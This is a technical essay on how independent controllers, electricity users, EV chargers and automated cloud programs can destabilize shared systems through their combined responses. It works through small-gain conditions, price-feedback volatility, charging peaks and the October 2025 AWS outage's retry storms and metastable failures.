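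The conditions require some cooperation before the controllers start. Each local correction has to stabilize its own subsystem, and all the corrections together have to stabilize the whole plant. The sum of the end-of-horizon costs must fall quickly enough under these corrections, so the controllers can't choose their objectives completely freely. The first announcements have to be compatible with one another. The bounds also have to be consistent with one another, which is harder than it may seem because each controller's bound depends on its neighbours'.

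### When the bounds fit together

Suppose that two subsystems obey

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + u₁ + 0.8x₂,
x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + u₂ + 0.2x₁,

and that each local correction has a gain of 0.4, so that half of any error remains after one step. If a disturbance adds up to d at every step, the error can build up to d + d/2 + d/4 + … = 2d. System 2 may deviate by e₂, which disturbs system 1 by up to 0.8e₂ per step, so system 1's error can reach 1.6e₂. In the other direction, system 2's error can reach 0.4e₁. The bounds must therefore satisfy

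e₁ > 1.6e₂ and e₂ > 0.4e₁.

Bounds of 2 and 1 work. The errors can then reach 1.6 and 0.8, which leaves the controllers 0.4 and 0.2 for changing their plans.

Combining the two inequalities gives e₁ > 1.6 × 0.4 × e₁, which is possible only because 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 is below 1. Control engineers call the requirement that this product be below 1 a small-gain condition. A deviation in system 2 causes one in system 1, which causes another in system 2, and if the deviation shrinks each time around the loop, it dies out. One of the influences may exceed 1, as here, if the other is small enough. In larger networks, the product must be below 1 around every loop, after the engineer has increased each influence to allow for several neighbours deviating at once.

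The table shows what happens if system 1 affects system 2 more strongly. The eigenvalues are for the two systems with only the local corrections acting.

| Effect of x₂ on x₁ | Effect of x₁ on x₂ | Product of influences | Workable bounds | Largest eigenvalue (magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | Yes, such as 2 and 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.28 | None | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.28 | None | 0.75 |

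In the second row, the condition correctly rules out an unstable system. In the third, it rules out a stable system because it depends only on the size of each influence, not its sign. The minus sign makes each deviation come back around the loop with the opposite sign and partly cancel itself.

The bounds also loosen as the product approaches 1. If an outside disturbance of up to 0.1 per step hits both systems in the first row, the smallest possible bounds are about 1.44 and 0.78, whereas both would be 0.2 without coupling.

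*A review on distributed predictive control*, by Farina, Betti and colleagues, describes a later version that also covers coupling through inputs, because the controllers announce their planned inputs as well as their states. This version could therefore handle the small two-state plant with coupling c = 1.5, where unrestricted controllers made the deviation grow by 80 percent per step. If the local corrections have a gain of 0.1, the product of the influences is 0.56. With a gain of 0.45, which each controller would choose if it were alone, the product is 1.5 and the condition fails. However, when the gentler corrections act alone, the hardest kind of deviation shrinks by only 5 percent per step, which is slower than the 10 percent it would shrink with no control at all.

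### Performance in simulations and with three robots

Farina and Scattolini tested their scheme on a simulated plant that is unstable without control. It had four states and two controllers, which planned four steps ahead. The plant reached its target, and they judged the performance loss compared with centralized control to be insignificant.

In the simulation, controller 1's planned input at the first step was at the limit the scheme allowed, but its actual input was far from the physical limit because the controller was reserving capacity in case its neighbour deviated. In the example with bounds of 2 and 1, controller 1 has to reserve 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 units of input for corrections. If its input can't exceed 1, its plan can use only 0.36. Bounds ten times tighter would reduce the reserve to 0.064 but would also leave only 0.04 for changing the plan.

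*Realization issues, tuning, and testing of a distributed predictive control algorithm* (Betti, Farina and Scattolini, 2014) compared the scheme with centralized control in three more simulations. The scheme's cost function was 6% higher for heating a four-room building, 8% higher for a system of four water tanks and about 1% higher for five flotation tanks in a row. These losses are small for controllers that never negotiate, but the building, at least, was an easy test. Its two controllers each heated one apartment, and in the model, a room 1 °C warmer than the adjacent room in the other apartment warms that room by only about 0.002 °C per ten-second time step.

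Farina and colleagues also report a test with three small wheeled robots, which reached their goals in under a minute without colliding. This confirms that the method can run on real equipment, although a single laptop calculated all the robots' inputs. The test provides no evidence about the small-gain condition, because the robots' movements don't physically affect one another.

Farina and colleagues describe their controllers' choices as maxmin strategies, a term from game theory. Each controller prepares for the worst its neighbours are permitted to do, instead of seeking the best reply to their current plans. This protects stability, but the outcome is generally not the best one for the whole plant because the controllers' goals still differ.

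### Re-planning one at a time

Another way to make neighbours predictable is to let only one controller change its plan at a time. *A distributed NMPC scheme without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Grüne and Worthmann, 2010) describes such a scheme by Richards and How for systems that affect one another only through shared limits, such as vehicles that must keep a minimum distance apart.

In each sampling period, agent 1 re-plans first, treating the other agents' latest plans as fixed, and sends its predicted trajectory to all of them. Agent 2 then re-plans around agent 1's new trajectory and the remaining agents' old ones, and so on. After the last agent has re-planned, every agent applies the first action of its plan. Each agent minimizes only its own cost, but the group never violates a shared limit as long as each agent can find a permitted plan on its turn. Richards and How ensure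 that such a plan exists by requiring every plan to end in a safe region around the agent's target. An agent that finds nothing better can then follow its old plan to that region and stay there.

This guarantee takes time, since the last agent has to wait for all the others. But *A Consistency Constraint-Based Approach to Coupled State Constraints* (2022) notes that most available schemes for such shared limits on states require agents to work in sequence. The agents also need a complete set of conflict-free plans before they start. Grüne and Worthmann remove the requirement that plans end in a safe region, so agents can use shorter horizons and resolve a conflict when it falls within the horizon. Their proof of stability instead needs a condition on how quickly each agent can approach its target while avoiding the others.

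The order can also determine which controller benefits. Suppose the two plant units from the steam example start at zero, and each has a target equal to the entire supply. If unit 1 plans first, it takes everything. Unit 2 gets nothing, and later turns don't change this, because giving up steam would move unit 1 away from its target.

### Preparing for anything a neighbour might do

Controllers can also do without announcements. In *Plug-and-Play Model Predictive Control based on robust control invariant sets* (Riverso, Farina and Ferrari-Trecate, 2012), each controller treats its neighbours' entire permitted range as a disturbance. It calculates a tube, a band around its planned trajectory that the actual state can't leave whatever the neighbours do within their limits. In the basic version, the controllers exchange nothing while the plant is running, yet the plant remains stable and within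 its limits. When an operator adds a subsystem, only that subsystem and those it affects need new controllers.

This approach limits coupling more strictly. If a neighbour's permitted range is too large, no tube fits within the controller's own limits. Riverso and colleagues point out that coupling around a loop must therefore be small enough, and compare this requirement to the small-gain condition. The physical limits replace the announced bounds, and engineers usually can't adjust physical limits to meet this requirement. For the two systems with influences of 1.6 and 0.4, bounds of 2 and 1 worked. If both states instead had to stay between −1 and 1, the same local corrections would fail, because system 1's error could reach 1.6.

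*Distributed Model Predictive Control Using a Chain of Tubes* (Hernandez and Trodden, 2016) combines the two approaches. Each controller first makes a cautious plan that allows for its neighbours' full range of possible behaviour, and sends them this plan. It then makes a second, better plan that allows only for deviations from the plans it has received. Unlike in Farina and Scattolini's scheme, a controller may replace its whole announced plan at each time step, and nobody has to supply the first announcements. However, each controller has to solve up to two optimization problems per step, and its second plan has to stay close to its first.

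Researchers are extending these methods beyond linear plants. For example, *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models* (2026) treats the neighbours' inputs as bounded disturbances in plants modelled by neural networks.

### Checking the influence over several steps

The small-gain condition can reject stable systems partly because it considers one step at a time. Noroozi and Sharifi (2026), in *Distributed model predictive control via finite-step control Lyapunov functions*, relax it by letting deviations grow for a while, provided they have shrunk after M steps. They give this example:

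x₁⁺ = 1.2x₁ − 10x₂,
x₂⁺ = 0.05x₁ − 1.2x₂.

Over one step, each variable multiplies its own deviation by 1.2 in magnitude, so the test fails. Over two steps, the cross-effects cancel exactly and each variable keeps 0.94 of its original deviation, so the test passes. The earlier system with effects of 0.8 and −0.4 also passes over two steps, where the product of the influences falls from 1.28 to 0.37. If a network's deviations die out exponentially, it will pass the test over some number of steps.

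A system can pass this test and still swing widely before it settles. In Noroozi and Sharifi's example, a deviation of 1 in x₂ alone causes a deviation of −10 in x₁ one step later, before x₁ returns to zero. They therefore check separately that the states stay within their limits at every step.

Noroozi and Sharifi's controllers each minimize a local cost and exchange forecasts, with margins for error, once per time step. They don't have to stay within a fixed distance of an old announcement, but unpredictable neighbours still cause problems. The proof guarantees convergence to the target only if the difference between forecasts and actual behaviour shrinks to zero. If the difference only stays bounded, the distance from the target stays bounded too. The controllers also have to pass two further checks at every update to be sure of finding a permitted plan at the next update. Noroozi and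 Sharifi tried the method on a laboratory microgrid with only two power units.

### When a controller breaks its commitment

All of Farina and Scattolini's guarantees depend on each controller staying within its bound, and one failure can quickly cause another. In the example with bounds of 2 and 1, if system 2 deviates by 3, it disturbs system 1 by 2.4 in a single step. System 1 may then exceed its own bound even though its controller is working correctly.

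An unexpectedly large disturbance can cause such a failure by accident. Betti and colleagues have the affected controller broadcast an emergency message, after which all the controllers calculate new announcements. The simplest way is to keep a centralized controller on standby, but Betti and colleagues acknowledge that this would remove much of the benefit of dividing control. They provide two procedures that need only repeated exchanges between neighbouring controllers. One is guaranteed to work but applies only when the plant is already near its target, while the other has no comparable guarantee but worked well in their simulations. In the building, the controllers recovered after a sudden drop in one room's temperature, such as an open door might cause.

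As under cooperative control, a controller might do better on its own objective by breaking its commitment. The scheme prevents this only because the engineers build the bound into each controller's optimization as a constraint. If separate owners could edit that constraint, they would need a way to detect violations and a reason to comply.

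## Many electricity users responding to one price

Most of the controllers discussed so far worked in small groups and could exchange plans. Electricity users number in the millions and know little about one another beyond what they can infer from a shared price. Their combined response can stabilize or destabilize the system, depending on how many respond, how strongly and how soon.

### A price that follows demand

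*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2012) analyses a market in which households pay the current wholesale price. The market operator announces a price before each short interval, such as five minutes, so it has to predict demand. In the simplest version, it assumes demand will stay the same as in the previous interval and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit of that amount. Households then choose how much electricity is worth buying at this price, and the operator uses their new demand as its next prediction.

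Let D(p) be total demand at price p, and S(p) the amount that producers would supply at that price. Each new price p⁺ then satisfies

S(p⁺) = D(p).

The price can rest where supply equals demand, but it doesn't necessarily get there. Elasticity measures how strongly each side responds: it is the percentage by which demand falls, or supply rises, when the price goes up by 1%. Near the resting point, each interval multiplies the percentage error in the price by

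−(elasticity of demand) / (elasticity of supply).

The minus sign appears because a high price reduces demand, which leads to a low price in the next interval. Small errors die out if demand is less elastic than supply. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the price converges from any starting point if this holds at every price. They also found a more general condition that covers some markets where demand is more elastic than supply at certain prices.

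In one of their examples, the elasticity of supply is 1 and the elasticity of the responsive demand is 2. If all demand is responsive and the price starts 1% too high, demand is about 2% too low. The next price is then about 2% too low, which makes demand about 4% too high. After six intervals, or half an hour, the price is 89% too high.

Demand that doesn't respond to the price makes this market more stable. If a quarter of the demand at the resting point is responsive, the elasticity of total demand is 0.5, and a small error halves each interval. If more than half is responsive, small errors grow. Roozbehani and colleagues likewise concluded that volatility would barely change if only a small part of the population paid real-time prices. A successful trial with a few percent of households would therefore be weak evidence that the same tariff is safe when everyone is on it.

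Random changes in demand can cause large fluctuations even in a stable market. Roozbehani and colleagues derived an upper bound on these fluctuations that is proportional to 1/(1 − r), where r is the largest ratio of the two elasticities. The bound is ten times as high at r = 0.95 as at r = 0.5.

Other simulations covered a day of five-minute prices. In one market, responsive demand replaced all but 7.5% of the fixed demand, and prices fluctuated 51 times as much as they did without real-time pricing. In another market, with different costs and preferences, 70% of the fixed demand remained and demand fluctuated 2.3 times as much.

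In the simulations, predicting demand by averaging several past intervals could correct small errors for ratios up to about 3, but it could not ensure convergence from every starting price once the ratio exceeded about 1.05. Users may also have little reason to respond more gently. Those who can adjust quickly lose little from price volatility, and storage owners can profit from it by buying when prices are low and selling when they are high.

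The model leaves out transmission limits and the effect of past consumption on current demand, such as when a battery is already full. It also assumes that users don't tell the operator in advance how much they would buy at each price. If they did, the operator would have to guess less, but Roozbehani and colleagues expect that storage and postponed consumption would still create feedback.

### Charging in the same cheap hours

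A shared price can overload local equipment even if the price doesn't react to demand. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural German network in which 99 homes and small businesses share a transformer rated at about 250 kW. In the main case, 30% of them had an electric vehicle, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels. The table shows the highest load on the transformer in a winter week.

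| How the devices choose their times | Peak load, % of the transformer's rating |
|---|---|
| No vehicles or heat pumps | 38 |
| Each vehicle has its own random start time | 79 |
| All vehicles start at 6 p.m. or on later arrival | 138 |
| Each device minimizes its own electricity cost | 253 |
| A central schedule minimizes the peak | 38 |

The vehicles used the same amount of energy in every case that included them. When each device minimized its own cost, it drew full power in the cheapest quarter-hours, and all the devices ranked the quarter-hours in the same order. Each vehicle charges at 11 kW, and 23 charging at once exceed the transformer's rating without any other load. In runs without heat pumps or solar panels, the peak rose from 143% of the rating when 30% of the connections had a vehicle to 478% when 90% did.

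When Hein and colleagues made the heat pumps differ in power, efficiency and storage, the peak fell by only 1–3%, because the devices still responded to the same prices. Adding a grid fee that varied by time of day mostly moved the peak. It occurred during the reduced-fee hours in 99 of 104 simulated weeks, and the fee never lowered it by more than about a tenth.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, found a similar effect among real drivers in Alberta. They randomly assigned the owners of 202 electric vehicles to three groups. One group received a reward for charging in off-peak hours, a second let an app schedule its charging, and a control group had neither. Few participants were neighbours, so the researchers grouped the vehicles into imaginary transformers with about ten vehicles each and calculated how far charging would have exceeded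 each transformer's capacity.

The off-peak reward reduced overloads by about 70% in peak hours but raised them by 133% in off-peak hours. App scheduling reduced peak overloads by almost as much and did not significantly change off-peak overloads. On average, a transformer's highest demand was 24% above the control group's with the reward and 17% below it with the app. In an additional simulation, the gap between the reward group and the control group widened as the number of vehicles per transformer grew.

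Central scheduling works only for vehicles whose owners sign up. The drivers in Alberta had volunteered for an experiment. By contrast, in *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) tested offers on nearly all of a California utility's known electric-vehicle households without solar panels. Only 1.0% joined a scheduling programme without payment, and 4.6% joined for $40 a month. Even those who joined rarely switched the scheduling on.

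### When enough users move the price

Hein and colleagues' simulation used prices fixed in advance, so cheap hours stayed cheap no matter how many vehicles charged in them. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, found the same assumption in 34 of 38 simulation studies and argues that it greatly exaggerates the problem. When a national fleet charges in the cheapest hours, it raises the price in those hours, which makes other hours attractive too.

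Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had a vehicle that charged and discharged according to the price. When the vehicles did not affect the price, the highest load on the households' network rose by 260%, after adjusting for the extra electricity the vehicles used. The increase was only 5% when the national price responded to vehicles in 190,000 similar networks.

Here a larger population makes the system safer, because it has more influence on the price. If the national fleet were a quarter as large but the local network kept the same number of vehicles, the local peak would rise by 78%. The wholesale price reflects national demand, not the load on a particular transformer, so it does little to protect a neighbourhood that adopts electric vehicles early.

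Field studies of electric vehicles are less reassuring, though they come from places where few people own one. Five of the six that Hirth reviewed found new peaks in demand. The exception was a trial in Utrecht that added a fee based on the load on the local transformer, and congestion fell by 21%.

Hirth calculated the equilibrium directly, assuming that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how their customers will respond. According to Hirth, anecdotal evidence suggests that retailers don't yet do this. If they don't, the market might not reach the equilibrium. Suppose 100 vehicles can charge in either of two hours, and the busier hour always costs more. At equilibrium, 50 charge in each hour. But if every owner chooses the hour that was cheaper the night before, all 100 vehicles switch hours together every night. If all 100 start in the first hour and only a tenth of the owners in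 the more expensive hour switch each night, the number in the first hour falls to 90, then 81, and after a week stays between about 48 and 53.

### An illustration with N agents

With any number of agents, an equilibrium is still distinct from the process of searching for it. In some countries, energy companies can earn money by adjusting their output or consumption when the grid has too much or too little power. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) warns that these companies, seeking profit, may all respond to a price signal at once.

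Suppose the grid is short of 100 MW and each company adds 10 MW. Ten companies cover the shortage exactly, but 25 turn it into a surplus of 150 MW. If the 25 companies respond to the surplus in the same proportion, each cuts 15 MW, which creates a shortage of 225 MW.

This response can be optimal for each agent if it ignores the others. Let x be the imbalance and uᵢ the correction by agent i, which minimizes

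(x + uᵢ)² + 9uᵢ².

The first term penalizes the imbalance that would remain if the agent were alone, and the second penalizes its effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives uᵢ = −0.1x. But all N corrections affect the same imbalance, so

x⁺ = x + Σuᵢ = (1 − 0.1N)·x.

A single agent removes 10% of the imbalance per step, and ten agents remove all of it in one step. With 11 to 19 agents, the imbalance changes sign at every step but still shrinks. With 20, it alternates forever between a shortage and an equally large surplus, and with more than 20 it grows. With 25, each step multiplies the imbalance by −1.5, so after ten steps it is about 58 times its original size.

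Now suppose that each agent takes the others' corrections into account and minimizes (x + Σuⱼ)² + 9uᵢ², where the sum includes every agent's correction. Its best reply is

uᵢ = −0.1·(x + the sum of the others' corrections).

If all the corrections are best replies to one another, each is −x/(9 + N), and

x⁺ = 9x/(9 + N).

This equilibrium is stable for any number of agents. With 25 agents, about 26% of the imbalance remains after one step.

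However, the agents still have to find the equilibrium. Suppose they start from the same plan and repeatedly switch to their best replies, all at the same time. Each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by −(N − 1)/10, so the plans converge only if N is below 11. With 25 agents and x = 1, the equilibrium correction is about −0.03, but plans that start at zero go to −0.1, then 0.14, then −0.44.

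Moving only a fraction 1/N of the way to the best reply changes the factor to 0.9·(1 − 1/N), which is always below 1. (If the agents start from different plans, they still converge, but more slowly.)

| Agents | Imbalance per step, agents ignore one another | Imbalance per step, at equilibrium | Distance from equilibrium per round, full moves | Distance per round, moves of 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
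| 5 | × 0.5 | × 0.64 | × −0.4 | × 0.72 |
| 10 | × 0 | × 0.47 | × −0.9 | × 0.81 |
| 15 | × −0.5 | × 0.38 | × −1.4 | × 0.84 |
| 20 | × −1 | × 0.31 | × −1.9 | × 0.855 |
| 25 | × −1.5 | × 0.26 | × −2.4 | × 0.864 |

Fifteen agents can do worse when they know about one another. The system is stable if they ignore one another, but if they exchange plans and make full moves, those plans diverge.

The size of the moves also has to suit the number of agents. Moving halfway in each round works for up to 30 agents but not for more. Moving 1/N of the way, where N is the number of agents, works for any number, but only if each agent knows roughly how many others there are.

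Even when the agents reach the equilibrium, they correct too little of the imbalance, because each benefits from the others' efforts. If 25 agents minimized the sum of their costs instead, about 1.4% of the imbalance would remain after one step. For an initial imbalance of 1, each agent's cost would be 0.014 instead of 0.078.

### Delay and identical rules

Delay lowers the number of agents that the system can tolerate. If the agents ignore one another and respond to a measurement that is one step old, then

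x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1N·x(t−1),

and the system is stable only with fewer than ten agents, half the previous limit. Ten agents, which were ideal without the delay, now produce an endless cycle. Starting from two successive values of 1, the imbalance goes to 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. With measurements two steps old, the system tolerates only six agents. The agents keep correcting an imbalance that earlier corrections have already removed.

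Identical decision rules can make the agents' responses coincide. Varying only the strength of the responses doesn't prevent this. If ten of the 25 agents had a gain of 0.05, ten had a gain of 0.15 and five kept the original 0.1, the gains would still add up to 2.5 and the imbalance would behave exactly as before. Varying when the agents respond, or what they respond to, helps more.

Rules that choose the cheapest option are especially sensitive to small price differences. A slightly lower price in one hour can attract every flexible vehicle, whereas a proportional rule would shift only a little charging to that hour. In Hirth's equilibrium, vehicles spread out partly because the price differences shrink, so differences in driving habits and solar generation have more effect on when each one charges.

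### Random timing and smaller responses

Agents can avoid all acting at once by choosing their times at random. If each of the 25 agents acts in only 40% of the steps, independently of the others, ten act on average. The number varies, so some imbalance usually remains, typically about a quarter of the previous one instead of 1.5 times as large. Reducing each agent's gain from 0.1 to 0.04 has the same average effect without the random variation. Neither setting works for every number of agents. If 1,000 agents each acted in 40% of the steps, about 400 would act at once and turn the imbalance into one 39 times as large in the opposite direction.

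Any number of agents can safely act one at a time if each sees the result of the previous action. Each agent then removes 10% of the remaining imbalance, so about 7% is left after 25 turns. Hirth describes a simulation of 900 households that used a similar idea. When electric vehicles responded to a price posted in advance, peak demand was about 11 times as high as under a flat tariff. Updating the price after each vehicle's decision eliminated the new peak. The drawback, as with controllers that re-plan in turn, is that each agent must wait for those before it.

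In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require charge points to wait for a random time of up to 10 minutes before they start charging or change their power. Charge points must also be able to raise the maximum to 30 minutes on a remote command, and owners can cancel a delay.

Such short delays mainly prevent a sudden jump in demand. If 1,000 vehicles start charging at 11 kW when a cheap period begins, demand rises by 11 MW at once. Delays of up to ten minutes slow the rise to about 1.1 MW per minute. But if each vehicle needs an hour of charging, all 1,000 are charging together after ten minutes, so the peak is still 11 MW.

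Lowering the peak requires spreading charging start times over several hours. *Large-Scale Scenarios of Electric Vehicle Charging with a Data-Driven Model of Control* (2021) found that timers set for the start of a cheap period caused a spike of about 3 GW. Staggering the timers between 8 p.m. and 3 a.m. lowered the peak below its level under uncontrolled charging.

### Why a test of one agent is not enough

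A developer who tested one agent from the illustration would see the imbalance shrink by 10% per step without overshooting. The developer might decide that the agent was too slow and raise its gain from 0.1 to 0.5. The agent would do better in the test, halving the imbalance at every step. But if several ran at once, four would keep the imbalance oscillating forever, and five would make it grow. At the original gain, it would take 20 agents to keep the imbalance oscillating forever.

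The developer could not find the limit with the single-agent test, because the limit depends on the combined response of all the agents acting on the system. Estimating it requires knowing how many agents will respond, how strongly, and with what delay, or testing many of them together.

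## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Automated programs that share cloud servers can also overload them through their combined responses. On 19 and 20 October 2025, US-EAST-1, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) region in northern Virginia, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours. It began when two programs wrote to the same record in the wrong order. AWS repaired the record in under three hours, but other systems kept failing until the afternoon, partly because automatic responses to the fault created more work than those systems could handle.

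These programs were ordinary automation. None was an AI agent, and none forecast and optimized like the controllers that destabilized the simulated plants. The outage is therefore not evidence that competing optimizers cause such failures, but it does show harmful feedback in a large operating system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives these times, in Pacific time:

| Period | What was failing |
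|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Connections to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use |
| 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Launches of new virtual servers on EC2, AWS's server rental service |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which divide traffic among servers |

The failures spread to services that run code, manage containers, handle call centres and sign users in. Gremlin's *Reliability lessons from the 2025 AWS DynamoDB outage* mentions more than 17 million outage reports and lists Snapchat, Roblox, Reddit and Venmo among the affected companies. Some customers' data warehouses were unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

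### The shared record and the programs that updated it

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's system for translating names into numerical addresses. The record for DynamoDB's main name in the region leads to the addresses of its load balancers. There are hundreds of load balancers and their capacity changes often, so AWS automated the DNS updates.

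A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan for dividing traffic among them. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, write these plans to DNS. The copies run independently in separate zones of the region, so updates continue if one fails.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's names one by one. A lock on each name lets only one Enactor change it at a time. After finishing, the Enactor deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

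Just before the outage, one Enactor was unusually slow. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a conference talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor that finds a name locked waits before trying again, which engineers call back-off. Normally, all three Enactors would fail to get the lock about equally often, but this time one failed several times in a row and fell far behind while the Planner kept producing new plans.

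### How the record became empty

The table shows the order of events, using invented plan numbers from Howard's talk.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Faster Enactor | Plan in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is new enough | – | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Waits for locks | Applies plan 145 everywhere | 145 |
| 3 | Writes plan 110, relying on its old check | Starts the clean-up | 110 |
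| 4 | – | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |

This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a particular order. If the delayed Enactor had written plan 110 before the other Enactor wrote plan 145, the newer plan would have replaced the older one. Even after step 3, the next update would have corrected the record if the clean-up had not run first.

The Enactors could not repair the empty record because each update also had to save the current plan as a fallback, and there was no current plan to save. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record by hand at 2:25. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer for their cached copies of the empty record to expire.

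The failure had involved no feedback up to this point. The record became empty because of one badly timed sequence of events, and it stayed empty because the software could not handle a missing plan. A shared objective would not have helped, since all three Enactors already had the same job.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved fallback were all meant to improve reliability. Testing would probably not have revealed how they could interact. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing this sequence. After the outage, the team modeled the system mathematically and found that the original design was correct. Later software changes had introduced the race, so checking the design alone would have missed it.

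### A queue of work that expired before completion

Repairing DynamoDB's record did not restore EC2. A system called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server and has to check the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the database outage. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but a physical server without a lease could not accept new ones.

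At 2:25 a.m., the manager began renewing the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14, nearly two hours after the database had recovered, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28, every server had a lease again.

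This created a backlog in the next system, which sends network settings to new virtual servers. From 6:21, the delays meant that new servers could start but not connect to the network. The system returned to normal at 10:36.

### Health checks that removed working capacity

Load balancers use health checks to remove failing equipment from service. Because network settings were arriving slowly, new servers came into service before their settings were complete, and some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The equipment returned to service when the next check succeeded. These alternating results increased the load on the health-check system and delayed further checks. The delays triggered an automatic response that took whole zones out of service for some load balancers.

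Removing a zone can overload the others. If three equal zones each run at 70% of capacity, removing one pushes the other two to 105%. As Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains, when overloaded servers in one cluster crash, the load balancer sends their requests to other clusters, which may then crash too.

At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal of zones. This brought the healthy equipment back and resolved the connection errors an hour before the network delays ended, so the removals had been prolonging the failure. It's less clear whether the removals would have continued without the network delays that set them off, because those delays were still present.

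### Why a sensible retry can keep a service down

A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone because the system's own responses sustain it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for studying these failures. The collapse of EC2's lease manager fits the description well, since it continued after DynamoDB had recovered.

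Retries are the most common cause. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, which usually helps if the fault was brief. But when many clients do this at once, they can create a retry storm, in which the repeated requests keep the service too busy to answer in time. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 metastable failures in public incident reports, and retries sustained more than half of them. It also found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade.

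An example from Huang and colleagues, with a time limit added, shows how this works. A service can process 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Each client waits two seconds for an answer, then retries once. The service processes requests in order of arrival, including those whose clients have stopped waiting. A fault then reduces its capacity to 600 requests per second for either 10 or 20 seconds.

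| When capacity returns to 1,000 per second | After a 10-second fault | After a 20-second fault |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | 1,000 | 6,200 |
| Wait for a new request | 1 second | 6.2 seconds |
| Arrivals per second, including retries | 700 | 1,400 |
| Change in the queue per second | −300 | +400 |

After the shorter fault, the queue clears in just over three seconds. After the longer one, every client gives up before its answer arrives, so each request reaches the service twice. The service runs at full capacity but answers no request in time, and the queue keeps growing even though the fault has ended and the original load is still only 70% of capacity.

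The operator can shrink the queue by admitting fewer than 500 new requests per second, which keeps the total below 1,000 even with retries. Clients can also help by backing off, which means waiting before they retry. If they sent no retries for 14 seconds after the longer fault, the queue would fall to 2,000, short enough for new requests to get answers in time. The postponed retries would then have to arrive at fewer than 300 per second, or the queue would grow again. Clients often use exponential back-off, in which the wait increases after each failure, for instance from one second to two, four and eight.

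A shorter queue can keep a service from staying stuck after a surge in requests. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a service that normally ran at half its capacity of 10 requests per second. Clients waited five seconds for a response before retrying, up to five times. After a ten-minute surge, the service stayed stuck for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation if its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered if the limit was 35. At 10 requests per second, a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to process, which is within the clients' five-second limit, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

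Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that a standard queue without retries drains whenever the load is below capacity. With retries, their simulated service stayed overloaded for more than ten minutes after a surge, even though the load was 9.5 requests per second and the capacity was 10. Limiting the load to 8 requests per second let it recover quickly.

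Everyday measurements can hide this risk because, like the test of a single agent, they don't show what happens when everyone responds at once. Brooker (2021) warns that adding retries looks like an improvement because it lowers the daily error rate, but it also makes a small outage more likely to turn into a retry storm.

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* asks what will happen when AI agents amplify faults in this way. The arithmetic of a retry storm depends only on the load, the capacity and the time limits, so it applies to any client that retries, however it decides to do so. But the AWS outage can't show how AI agents would behave.

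### Components that destabilize one another

Retries are one case of a more general problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to components that destabilize one another as each tries to stabilize itself. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, such a failure requires a cycle of components in which each can push the next away from its normal state. A cycle doesn't always cause a failure, because the order and timing of the components' actions also matter.

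One of their cases, from a large gaming platform, resembles the AWS health checks. A manager was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending regular signals, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. After several servers crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. When the replacements started, there were too few of them, so they became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

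Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until all pending replacements have woken up, and proved that the system then recovers. The manager has the same goal as before and needs no information about the overload. For ordinary retry storms, they suggest exponential back-off or, better, processing original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting that back-off causes.

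### What AWS changed

| Problem | AWS's announced response | General method |
|---|---|---|
| An old plan overwrote a newer one | Fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans | Version check |
| Health checks removed too much capacity | Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove | Rate limit |
| A backlog slowed the delivery of network settings | Limit incoming work according to the length of the queue | Rate limit |
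| The lease manager could not catch up | Add tests of its recovery process | Testing |

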